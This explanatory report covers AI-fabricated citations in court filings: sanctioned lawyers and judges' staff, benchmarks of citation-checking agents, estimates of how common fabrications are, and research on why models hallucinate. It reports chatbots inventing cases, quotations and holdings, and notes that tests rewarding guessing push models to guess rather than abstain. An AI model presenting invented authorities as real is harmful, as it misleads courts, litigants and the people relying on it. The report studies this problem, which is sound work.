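The California order comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to settle arguments over documents. In April 2025 the plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

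The errors began with Trent Copeland, a lawyer who prepared an outline for the brief. ABA Journal quotes him as saying that the outline relied in part on CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are made for legal research, so Copeland was not relying only on a general chatbot. He sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. They put the material into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked it.

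The opposing lawyers could not have warned Wilner, because both sides filed at the same time. Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to Westlaw to read more. One long quotation, which strongly supported the plaintiff, was missing from the decision it was attributed to. Wilner emailed the plaintiff's lawyers about two authorities he could not confirm. Later that day they sent a revised brief that omitted those two but still contained about six other AI errors. In the covering email, they thanked him for catching the errors and assured him that they had updated the citations. He did not learn that they had used AI until he ordered a fuller explanation.

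Wilner wrote that he had come close to putting the false material into a judicial order. He caught it because he wanted to read the cases and looked them up, though he did not suspect they were fake. He refused the plaintiff's requests for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Knowing the law might not have exposed the fabrications, which Wilner said "weren't too far off the mark" as statements of the law. A reader who judged them by whether they sounded right would probably have let them pass.

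In two Georgia cases, false citations got into court orders. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. If a judge signs such a draft without checking its citations, any false ones become part of the court's order.

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes a divorce in which the wife asked the trial court to reopen the case, saying that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead without her. The court refused, in an order that cited two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have written the order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The wife pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. Lynch ignored the point in her reply, where 11 of the 15 case citations were fictitious or irrelevant. One fictitious citation supported a request that the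 wife pay the husband's legal fees.

The appeal court cancelled the order and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum, but made no finding about who or what had inserted the two invented cases. If the court had refused the appeal, as it was free to do, the order would have stood with those cases in it.

In *Payne v. State*, Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial, and a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, drafted the order denying it. Law & Crime reported that Leslie's draft was 37 pages long and the judge's final order was 33. The difference suggests that somebody edited the text, but the false citations remained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that at the Georgia Supreme Court's hearing in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the cited cases did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the point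 made, and three of the quotations were false.

According to Land (2026), more bad citations in *Payne v. State* came to light after the hearing. The Supreme Court first asked Leslie about nine in the trial court's order. Leslie admitted using AI and identified twelve more in her trial court filings, one of which seems not to exist. The justices then found another that she had missed. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. The court suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back for a new order, which neither side's lawyers may draft. It urged trial judges to review proposed orders with the possibility of AI use in mind.

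Two federal judges issued flawed orders in the summer of 2025 because their staff had used AI. Above the Law's *Senator Wants To Know How All These Fake Cites Ended Up In These Judicial Opinions* (2025) lists the errors in both. Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled in a securities lawsuit involving the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. His order contained quotations that do not appear in the cited cases and placed one case in the wrong jurisdiction. Henry Wingate of Mississippi paused a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order misquoted the law and mentioned parties and witnesses who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

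Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Charles Grassley. TribLive reported that a law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Wingate wrote that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but that this one reached the public docket before any of that review. FedScoop reported that Neals gave the same explanation. The two orders are therefore little evidence of how well a judge's usual checks work, since nobody had run them.

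The litigants noticed the errors, and both judges withdrew their orders, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*. The footnotes to a letter from Grassley date Neals's opinion to 30 June and the defence lawyers' complaint to 22 July, so the opinion had been public for three weeks when they complained. Litigants are well placed to catch these mistakes because they know who the witnesses are and what their own side has said.

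### Real cases, false contents

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a February order from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Elrod (2026) observed that the problem now often involves invented quotations or misstated law attributed to real decisions. She added that entirely fake cases are easier to recognise. She gave no figures for the change, which could have happened because models invent fewer cases or because filers now check only that a case exists.

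In *Fletcher*, the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in one brief. The brief attributed most of the quotations to real decisions, including several from the US Supreme Court, and one to the other side's brief. It also relied on a real case, *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, as a decision reversing a sanctions award, when the court in *Lewis* had affirmed the award.

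Heather Hersh, the lawyer who signed the brief, at first blamed the false quotations on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the case summaries on three free legal websites, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, and found none of the quotations. They concluded that Hersh had used AI to write much or all of the brief and fined her $2,500.

One search shows whether a case exists. If the reference leads nowhere, or leads to a case with another name, the reader knows at once that something is wrong. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson about their research, explains that checking for other kinds of error requires the opinion itself. To check a quotation, someone has to look for the exact words in the decision, allowing for brackets and omissions. Checking a page number requires a copy with the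 official page breaks. To check a statement of law, someone has to read enough of the decision to understand what the court held, and honest lawyers often disagree about that.

A quick search can even make a misrepresented authority look safer to cite. Anyone who looked up *Lewis v. Brown & Root* would have found a real case about the right subject, and would have discovered the error only by reading how the case ended.

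### How well software does

Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts to measure how well AI systems can do this checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, when chatbots were unlikely to have written any of them, and planted errors in half. The other 300 texts are statements generated by language models about what particular cases decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. They tested the systems on 390 of the 1,300 texts.

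Most of the systems were agents that could take up to 30 steps before answering. They could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, and open court opinions and search inside them, while keeping a list of what they had confirmed and what was still pending. Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, ran on Opus 4.8 with similar tools and a similar limit.

Recall is the share of the errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its flags that pointed to real errors. GPT-5 as an agent had the highest recall, 84.4%, but its precision was 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 76.1%, but its recall was 62.8%, so it missed more than a third of the errors. Developers have released stronger models since, so software can probably do better now.

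Recall varied a great deal with the type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores in the first row probably overstate how well fabricated citations are detected in practice. To be certain that a planted citation was false, Liu and colleagues used names of case reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", but chatbots usually name a real reporter. The second row is a better guide to fabrications like *Varghese*, where the citation leads to a different case. GPT-5 also found every error in that row.

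Without any tools, GPT-5 still found 58.2% of the errors. But people and software had planted most of them, some in reporters that a model could reject on sight, so the result is weak evidence that a model could recognise from memory the cases it made up itself, and so had grounds to doubt them.

Every system failed on page numbers, mainly for lack of data. Official page breaks are often available only in Westlaw and Lexis, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test texts, even though the typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

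Gaps in the free databases cause false alarms too. Of 27,949 different citations in the original briefs, 2,854 (about one in ten) were missing from CourtListener. Most of these cited Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The test texts contained 132 sound citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. Gemini's high false-alarm rate makes its perfect recall in the first two rows look less impressive, since a system that treats every missing case as fake will catch all the fakes.

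The better systems checked other sources before deciding whether a citation was real. When CourtListener had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case and number, and accepted the citation. Claude Code tended to search for the opinion by its content, which confirms that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number belongs to it.

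### Why most flags can be wrong

About a quarter of the citations in the researchers' set contained an error. Fabrications must be much rarer in ordinary filings, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose that a court receives 10,000 citations, of which 50 are fabricated. A checker with GPT-5's record would find all 50. About 10.2% of the 9,950 real citations would be missing from CourtListener, and the checker would wrongly flag a quarter of those, or about 254 citations, for a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%. Of the 304 citations flagged in total, about five out of six would refer to real cases.

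In general, if *b* is the share of citations that are fabricated, *r* the checker's recall and *f* the share of sound citations that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When a checker catches nearly all fabrications, most of its flags are wrong once its false-alarm rate, *f*, exceeds roughly the share of citations that are fabricated, *b*. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.5% for most flags to be right. Claude Code's record on missing citations gives a rate of about 1.1%, or 111 false alarms. If it also caught 47 of the 50 fabrications, as its score on non-existent cases suggests, 70% of its flags would be wrong. These figures count only false alarms caused by database gaps, so the real share of wrong flags would be higher.

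Such a checker could still save a lot of work. A clerk with a Westlaw subscription would have 304 citations to look up instead of 10,000, and could clear most of the false alarms with a single search each. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings in roughly this way, at or before filing, and have law clerks check the flagged citations. Treating a flag as proof of fabrication is dangerous because a pro se litigant who copied a real Westlaw number from another document may have no subscription to prove that the case exists.

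A more cautious checker would spare such people some trouble but miss more errors. Claude Code missed 28% of the false quotations and a third of the misrepresented content, and a hurried human reader is likely to miss those too.

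## How common are fabricated citations in court filings?

Nobody knows how many fabricated citations courts receive, because the available counts cover only court decisions that mention one. The largest list, Charlotin's database, contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

### What the lists include

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on false material generated by AI. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call.

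Some of the oldest entries, from spring 2023, are not clear cases of a court finding that AI fabricated citations. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian court found that a self-represented litigant's authorities did not exist, but wrote only that he had "perhaps" had help from a program such as ChatGPT. An entry from Manchester relies on a report in the *Law Society Gazette*, and it is unclear whether any court issued a formal decision. In Brazil, the electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT, which isn't a fabricated citation.

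Each entry also covers a case, which can involve several citations. Charlotin's single entry for *Mata v. Avianca* includes ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities.

Lexis and Westlaw attach a warning to decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications, and anyone with a subscription can search for the warning. UNC Law Library did this on 5 June 2026 and compared the results with Charlotin's American entries at the start of that month:

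| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US only | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 12% of each other, but Charlotin had more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. The lists probably miss the most cases in state courts.

Counts from other countries use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British entries in October, including suspected and disputed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026. The Bureau was looking for any problem with AI tools, and one of its cases concerns a police officer who asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would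 make a judge weep. A Canadian count stands at 111 decisions.

### Growth since 2023

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gave Charlotin's total as 129 around May 2025. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put it at 719 in January 2026, and it has more than tripled since. Some of this growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin added after he started the list in April 2025.

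Sorting the entries by decision date removes most of that problem. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Lawyers were involved in 4 of the American cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), based on its own analysis of court opinions, found a sevenfold increase during 2025. So the growth is real, at least in the number of cases that courts write about.

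The quarterly number of cases may have stopped growing in 2026. Robert reports Charlotin's figures as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

However, recent quarters always look low at first, because decisions take time to reach the database. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Adding the first quarter's cases to those gives 1,406 decided by the end of March. On 17 May the database had only 1,455 cases. If it was complete up to March, it held just 49 from the first seven weeks of the second quarter, which now has 435. Charlotin must have added many of the spring decisions weeks or months after the courts issued them. Compared with that early count, 117 cases less than eight weeks into the fourth quarter is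 not obviously low, and the third quarter's total could still rise above the second's.

### Why a count is not a rate

What matters for judging AI systems is the base rate, the share of filings that contain a fabricated citation. The number of recorded cases depends on the base rate and on several other things:

*recorded cases* = *N* × *a* × *h* × *d* × *w* × *c*

- *N* is the number of filings.
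- *a* is the share of filings that someone drafted with AI.
- *h* is the share of those in which a fabrication survives until filing.
- *d* is the chance that someone then detects it.
- *w* is the chance that a court writes about a detected fabrication.
- *c* is the chance that the database finds what the court wrote.

The base rate is *h* for AI-assisted filings and roughly *a* × *h* for all filings, ignoring the few fabrications that people produce without AI. The database gives only the product on the left, so its 2,334 cases could reflect either a common error that people rarely catch or a rare error that they nearly always catch. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that models invent fewer cases or that judges have seen so many fabrications that they no longer write about each one.

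A common shortcut is to divide the recorded cases by all court cases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides 955 American cases from Charlotin by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 that appear in Docket Alarm, a collection of court records. The result is one in about 41,000, or 0.002%. Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, calls hallucinations "extraordinarily rare" as a share of filings. Social Science Space mentions a similar argument, that the recorded cases are a tiny fraction of American litigation.

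Clio itself points out that the 955 are only the cases someone caught, and that the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI. The 40 million also include many cases that ended without anyone filing a legal argument, so they had no citations to get wrong. The total goes back to the start of 2023, when few people drafted court papers with chatbots, while most recorded fabrication cases are recent. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker, evidently Charlotin's, in which 1,264 of the 2,203 cases are from 2026 alone. The 0.002% figure is the recorded share of all litigation and is very weak evidence of how often an AI-assisted brief contains an invented case.

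### A low and a high estimate

A better estimate needs a smaller group of cases with official statistics and some measure of AI use. Federal civil cases brought by pro se plaintiffs come closest. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million civil filings, excluding prisoner petitions, in data from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, pro se plaintiffs started an average of 4,152 cases per quarter. Afterwards the average was 6,423, while the number of cases brought by lawyers fell slightly.

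To measure AI use, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 pro se complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. They came from civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory", where pro se filing had grown most. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on three features that previous research links to AI writing: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint was flagged if its average rank was above roughly the 75th percentile.

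Some complaints from before ChatGPT also passed the threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. The remaining increase was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 for complaints on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. Stricter and looser thresholds gave increases of between 10.3 and 15.4 points for the free-form complaints. The flagged share also correlated strongly with ChatGPT's user numbers, but two series that both rise for three years will do so even if they are unrelated.

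The 13.9% probably understates AI use. It misses people who rewrote the chatbot's text or used a chatbot only for a later brief, but it may include some who picked up the style of chatbots without using one. If AI was behind every pro se case above the old average, it would account for an upper figure of 35% of the cases filed since ChatGPT's release, not counting people who would have sued anyway but used AI to do it. The low estimate below therefore assumes that AI played a part in 50% of cases, since a larger share of AI users means a lower error rate for each of them.

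The number of recorded cases is also partly a guess. About 60% of Charlotin's American cases in June 2026 involved pro se litigants. If the share was the same in federal court, about 430 of the 720 federal cases involved them. Some of those will have been appeals, prisoners' cases or cases with a pro se defendant, which Cohen-Sasson's figures exclude, so the low estimate uses 300. The number of lawsuits is about 90,000, assuming 6,423 in each of the 14 quarters from December 2022 to May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because pro se filings were still rising when the official data ended in September 2025.

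| | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro se civil cases (*N*) | 90,000 | 90,000 | Official average, extended to May 2026 |
| Recorded cases | 300 | 430 | June 2026 count; the federal pro se share is assumed |
| AI-assisted share (*a*) | 50% | 13.9% | Assumption; Cohen-Sasson |
| Someone detects it (*d*) | 80% | 30% | Assumption |
| The court writes about it (*w*) | 80% | 50% | Assumption |
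| The database finds it (*c*) | 90% | 70% | Assumption |
| **Cases with a fabrication** | **about 520** | **about 4,100** | Recorded cases ÷ (*d* × *w* × *c*) |
| **Share of all pro se cases** | **0.6%** | **4.6%** | |
| **Share of AI-assisted cases (*h*)** | **1.2%** | **33%** | |

This estimate is per lawsuit. Clio's figures imply about five filings per lawsuit, so the share of individual filings with a fabrication would be lower. The estimate also averages over three and a half years in which recorded cases of fabrication grew enormously, so the 2026 rate is likely above the average.

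Even the low estimate is about 240 times Clio's 0.002%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of group. Dividing the 430 recorded cases by 90,000 gives 0.5%, even without allowing for undetected fabrications.

The chance of detection matters most and is the least known. Early dismissals probably reduce it. Among closed cases with free-form complaints, 47.8% of those Cohen-Sasson flagged ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Presumably, no opposing lawyer had read the complaint closely in some of the cases that ended early. The flagged complaints also had more citations to check, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others.

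But the chance of detection cannot be arbitrarily low. If it were 10% and the other high assumptions held, about 12,300 cases would contain a fabrication. If the AI-assisted share is 13.9%, only about 12,500 cases involved AI, so nearly all of them would have to contain a fabrication. Either people catch more than 10% of fabrications, or far more than 13.9% of pro se plaintiffs use AI.

The models' error rates provide another check. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, documents from eight ChatGPT models contained about 11 case citations each on average. If a model invents 1.2% of its citations, as the best of the eight did, about 13% of such documents will contain at least one invented citation. At the 6.6% they measured for GPT-5.1, about half will. Both results are calculated as if errors were spread evenly across documents, and would be lower if errors cluster in a few. Given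 these results, the 33% estimate for filings seems possible if hardly anyone checks, while the 1.2% estimate would probably require most users to catch the invented citations before filing.

### Lawyers, small firms and ChatGPT

Vaquill's download had 885 American entries involving litigants without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. In Lee's British collection, litigants without a lawyer make up 64% of entries and lawyers 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. So most recorded cases come from people without legal training, although lawyers bring most lawsuits, at least in federal civil courts.

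Lawyers brought about 429,000 federal civil cases over the same 14 quarters, and by the method used above, they would account for about 290 of the recorded federal cases. That is about one recorded case per 1,500 lawsuits, compared with one per 200 for pro se plaintiffs. The comparison is crude, partly because the 290 include lawyers who were defending a case. It also does not show that a pro se litigant who uses AI is seven times as likely to file a fabrication as a lawyer who does. Pro se litigants may use AI more often, and their fabrications may be caught more often because they usually face lawyers, who know how to look up a case.

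To separate these explanations, we would need to know what share of lawyers' filings AI helped to draft. Surveys that ask only whether lawyers use AI don't measure this, because a lawyer who once had a chatbot summarise an email and one who drafts every brief with it both count as users.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the size of each lawyer's firm in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two, K&L Gates (*Lacey*) and Morgan & Morgan (*Wadsworth*), had more than 1,000 lawyers.

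The 90% describes only the firms that got caught, so it does not show that small firms are more careless with AI. Comparing error rates also requires knowing what share of AI-assisted filings come from small firms. If small firms produce 90% of these filings, they err as often as large firms. If they produce 70%, they err nearly four times as often, and if they produce 95%, about half as often. Pfefferkorn does not give this share, though she describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices.

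Small firms may also get caught more often for the same error. The fabrications came from the plaintiff's lawyer in 56% of the 114 cases and from the defendant's in 31%. If small plaintiffs' firms often face large companies with well-staffed legal teams, their opponents have time to check their citations. Some lawyers also appear repeatedly, including one family-court attorney who accounted for four cases within 30 days.

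The database can't be used to rank AI systems by how often they invent cases, because about four in five entries don't identify the tool. Pfefferkorn found that 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. In Vaquill's later count, 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers named a tool, and about 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model. ChatGPT is by far the best-known chatbot, so its share may only reflect how many people use it.

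### Estimating what the lists miss

Biologists use capture-recapture estimation to count animals they cannot see. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. In general, if the two catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish and *m* fish are in both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. The same method works with overlapping lists.

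Lexis had 889 decisions and Westlaw had 797. If, for illustration, 700 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 889 × 797 / 700, or about 1,010. With an overlap of 600, it would be about 1,180.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a decision no more likely to be on the other. But both publishers collect decisions from the same courts, and both are more likely to find an opinion that discusses "hallucinated" citations at length than one that mentions an unverifiable case in a footnote. The lists therefore probably overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but they merged their own list with Charlotin's, so comparing the merged list with Charlotin's would necessarily show a large overlap.

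Even with independent lists, capture-recapture would estimate only how many decisions mention a fabrication, because every list begins with something a court wrote. A fabrication that nobody noticed cannot appear on any of them. In the formula for recorded cases, the method could help to estimate *c*, but not *d* or *w*.

Better reporting by courts would have a similar limit. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a more complete count of sanctions, but it would leave out fabrications that courts let pass with a warning and those that nobody detected.

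Two people could estimate how many fabricated citations go undetected by separately checking the same random sample of filings. If one found 40, the other found 60, and 30 of these were found by both, the sample would contain about 80, including about ten that both had missed.

### Audits with a known denominator

An audit checks a defined set of documents, whether or not anyone has complained about them. One audit of nearly 2,500 decisions of Canada's Federal Court found 38 wrong citations, or about one per 65 decisions. The rate per citation must be much lower, because a decision usually cites several authorities. Since even a court's own decisions sometimes contain wrong citations, a count of those in AI-assisted briefs would need to be compared with a figure like this one before anyone blamed AI for all of them.

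Nobody seems to have published an audit of citations in a random sample of court filings, but researchers have audited references in academic papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 113,588 references from 5,225 publications on computing education, dating from 2021 to April 2026. Software tried to match each reference to a publication in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. The researchers then flagged 225 references as suspicious because the title matched a real publication but the authors did not. They flagged another 239 that seemed to cite a computing education venue but had no matching title in either the ACM library or a search engine for academic papers.

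They searched for all 464 by hand and counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably false information. Only 30 references, in 14 papers, met that standard. Most of the other suspicious references were database errors, acceptable variants or ordinary human mistakes. Of the 30, 13 were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, much like Claude's citation in *Concord*. All 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained at least one.

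Thirty out of 113,588 is 0.03%, but this figure has some of the same flaws as Clio's. Most of the references date from before 2025, and the ACM library had no match for 73,968 of them. The researchers investigated only the 904 of those that appeared to cite a computing education venue, so they would have missed a fabricated reference to a psychology journal. Denny and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound, and it covers only papers that had already passed peer review.

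Two larger audits found a similar trend. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences and found that the share with a hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Yin examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinated. There were too many references to check by hand, so the estimate is based on the rise in references that match no known publication, compared with the years before language models.

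The two conference audits found at least one invented reference in 2% to 3% of recent papers. This is within the 0.6% to 4.6% range estimated above for pro se lawsuits, but it only weakly supports that estimate, because researchers and pro se litigants differ in how they use AI and how carefully they check its output. An audit of court filings could measure the rate more directly, but it would need access to Westlaw or Lexis and a random sample of briefs, including unchallenged ones.

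## Do better models and legal databases end the problem?

Charlotin attributes the apparent dip in recorded cases during 2026 largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, most fabricated citations come from a capability limit, and more knowledge and better databases should gradually remove them. A good theoretical argument supports this view and also explains why a model would invent cases even if all its training text were true.

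### Why accurate training text does not prevent errors

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers teach this base model to answer questions and follow instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining alone makes some errors unavoidable.

Writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting statements into true and false, because to write only true statements, a model must in effect reject every false one. So a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will write some false ones.

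To make this exact, they turn the base model into a classifier. Half of its test items are true statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are random picks from all plausible false statements. The classifier accepts a statement as true if the model's probability of writing it exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. If *V* is the number of true statements and *q* is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, then

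*share of false statements the model writes* ≥ 2*q* − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

The factor of two comes from adding two kinds of mistake. Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction *f* of the false statements. The model writes each of these with a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up at least *f* of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects true statements that make up a fraction *m* of the training text. A well-calibrated model gives about the same fraction *m* of its output to rejected statements. True ones can make up at most *V*/*E* of the output, so the rest of the rejected statements must be false. The model's error rate is therefore at least about *f* + *m*. The two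 halves of the test count equally, so *q* is the average of *f* and *m*, and *f* + *m* is 2*q*.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many of these facts a model has not seen from the number that appear exactly once in its training text. If many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

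### Court decisions as arbitrary facts

The name *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* doesn't indicate that the case is in volume 995 at page 348, just as a person's name doesn't indicate their birthday. The year narrows down the volume, but the page is arbitrary, and there are far more possible wrong answers than the 364 for a birthday. The reference for a routine trial court ruling may appear only once in a model's training data, or never if only Westlaw and Lexis carry the ruling.

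Suppose the training text links case names to their references 10,000 times. Famous decisions account for 7,000 of these links, and the other 3,000 come from decisions that appear only once. A well-calibrated base model would get at least about 30% of references wrong when asked about a similar mix of cases. A lawyer looking for an obscure precedent would probably see a higher error rate. These numbers are illustrative, and Kalai and colleagues give no figure for court decisions.

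Kalai and colleagues stress that their result makes hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound would not apply to it because it would no longer imitate the training text, and post-training can move a chatbot in the same direction. So missing knowledge explains why a chatbot fails to name the right case, but not why it names a false one instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues blame this guessing largely on tests that reward it.

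### The first measurements

If the theory is right, models should make more errors on obscure decisions than on famous ones. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in four models from 2023, which did better on prominent cases and on cases from prominent courts. The study asked them more than 800,000 questions about a sample of 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts. The 14 kinds of question included which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion and what the central holding was.

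Dahl and colleagues' main error rates range from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. These rates cover the nine kinds of question whose answers they could check against existing records. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including naming the wrong judge or claiming that a court affirmed a decision it had reversed, but did not count abstentions, which were rare. The 58% is therefore not the share of citations that GPT-4 would invent in a brief. Most of the harder questions had no records to check against, so they asked each one twice and counted contradictions. This method misses any error that a model repeats.

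Retrieval tools did better, with error rates of 17% to 33% in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the study of legal research products by Magesh and colleagues mentioned earlier. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), Lexis+ AI had the lowest rate and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research the highest, while GPT-4 without a legal database erred 43% of the time. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so many of these errors involved real cases. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but a link can lead to a real decision that does not support the answer.

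Later evidence on retrieval tools is more limited. *Fact or Fiction?*, a 2025 Princeton thesis, reports that Westlaw's tool had improved since earlier tests but still hallucinated repeatedly.

LLRX argues that models have improved fairly consistently from one generation to the next, citing error rates of 69% for GPT-3.5 and 58% for GPT-4 on the questions in *Large Legal Fictions*. But two models from one company are too few to show whether the improvement continues.

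### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues provide such a series in the drafting experiment mentioned earlier. They tested eight models, from a late 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so pro se litigants would probably have used these models.

The researchers collected court filings with fabricated citations and reconstructed prompts that might have produced them. They gave the same 92 prompts to every model. In one, a plaintiff objects to a recommendation that she pay court fees. The prompt lists her reasons, including that she has no income of her own, and tells the model to "cite relevant cases to support the objection". American courts rule on fee waivers constantly, so if a model invents a case here, it is probably not because there are no relevant cases to cite.

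The eight models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which Liu and colleagues checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only fabricated citations, not real cases that failed to support the argument, so the total error rate must be higher.

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best earlier model slightly exaggerates the increase, because the lowest of several measured rates is probably partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, and the study's test gives a p-value of 0.001.

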